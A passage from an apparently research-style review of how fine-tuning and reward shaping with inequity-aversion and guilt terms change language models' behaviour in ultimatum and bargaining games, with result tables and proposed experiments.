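Lu and colleagues then tried to change the model itself through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked examples. For each of two utility functions, they calculated the best choices in 400 versions of the prisoner's dilemma and trained GPT-4o on the calculations and answers. The first function is self-interested and counts only the player's own payoff. The second, based on Immanuel Kant's philosophy, gives equal weight to that payoff and to what the player would get if the other player acted the same way.

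Neither function penalises inequality. Lu and colleagues even selected most of the examples so that an inequity-averse player would have chosen differently. But the fine-tuned models became much more likely to refuse unequal offers in the ultimatum game:

| Split (proposer/responder) | People accept | GPT-4o before fine-tuning | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
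| 70/30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 75/25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 80/20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 85/15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |
| Average of six splits | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

A self-interested responder should accept all of these offers, since even 15 points are better than the 10 it gets by refusing. But the self-interested version usually refused 25, though it nearly always accepted 30. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this implies an α between 0.3 and 0.5, because 25 − 50α has to be below 10 and 30 − 40α above 10. Lu and colleagues estimate its α at −0.03 from all three games combined. An estimate of average behaviour across games can therefore be badly wrong about when an agent will refuse an offer.

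According to Lu and colleagues' account of the Kantian utility function, the Kantian version should also accept any offer. The training therefore changed the models' behaviour considerably in a game not among the training examples, but in the wrong direction. The harm would not show up if two copies of a fine-tuned model played each other, because both versions always offered an equal split as proposers. The people in the comparison group chose the unequal split about half the time, and the model would lose points by refusing those offers.

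One could use the same method with the Fehr-Schmidt formula and include ultimatum games among the examples. Acceptance rates for splits outside the training data would show whether the model had learned the weights or only memorised answers.

### Adding an inequity penalty to the reward

None of the four reinforcement learning studies above includes the other side's gain in the reward, so they don't show what an inequity penalty would do in these models. Chawla and colleagues' small network had fewer failed negotiations when its reward included the penalties, but a model that already has bargaining habits could respond differently. The penalty could be calculated in Liu and colleagues' simulations, because the program that calculates the buyer's reward already has both the budget and the cost.

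A bargaining model can calculate its own gain from a deal but not the other side's. Suppose a buyer with a budget of $100 and an α of 0.6 can buy for $80. If the seller's cost is $60, both gain $20 and there is no inequity penalty. If the cost is $20, the seller gains $60, which is $40 more than the buyer, and the deal is worth 20 − 0.6 × 40 = −4 to the buyer. The buyer should therefore accept in the first case and refuse in the second, even though the price is the same. The buyer has to guess the seller's cost from the conversation, and the seller can benefit from exaggerating it.

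The training method also affects what guilt can do. Bergemann and colleagues let the model attempt each negotiation eight times. They subtract the average reward from the reward of each attempt and divide by the standard deviation. The model then becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with high scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that a buyer makes five attempts, four of which end in a deal:

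| Buyer's share | Selfish reward | Score | Reward with β = 0.3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0.00 | 54 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 70 | 0.32 | 58 | 0.41 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.63 | 62 | 0.58 |
| 90 | 90 | 0.95 | 66 | 0.74 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.90 | 0 | −1.97 |

The guilt penalty roughly halves the score gap between a 90% share and a 60% share, from 0.95 to 0.49. Without the failed attempt, the four scores would be the same under both rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller differences. A guilt weight (β) below 0.5 therefore has an effect only when some attempts fail or leave the buyer with the smaller share. If 92% of negotiations succeed, about half the groups of eight contain no failure. With a β of 0.7, the order reverses and the 60% share scores highest.

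A good test would train the 30-billion-parameter model as buyer and as seller under four rewards: selfish, envy only (α = 0.6), guilt only (β = 0.7), and both. All versions should use the same products, number of training rounds and value for a failed deal. The comparison should include an untrained model prompted to bargain fairly, since a prompt may achieve the same result without training. Several training runs per reward would show how much the results vary by chance.

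If the theory applies to language models, a buyer with a β of 0.7 should settle near an equal split even with a seller that would accept 16 units. To test envy, the buyer must also be able to learn from refusals. The researchers would continue training a selfish buyer against the envious seller, and another copy of that buyer against a selfish seller for the same number of rounds. If the buyer can dictate the price, its share should fall from 84% towards 73% against the envious seller, whose acceptance threshold is 27.3 units.

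The researchers should then test all the agents against models from other families. In one of Tabacof and Joglekar's training runs, at ten times the standard learning rate, the gain came mainly against the test buyer from the same family as the training partners. Some products should also cost more than the buyer's budget, to check that the agents still walk away when no deal makes sense. The envy term works as a bargaining tool if the envious seller earns more money per negotiation than the selfish one, counting failed negotiations as zero.
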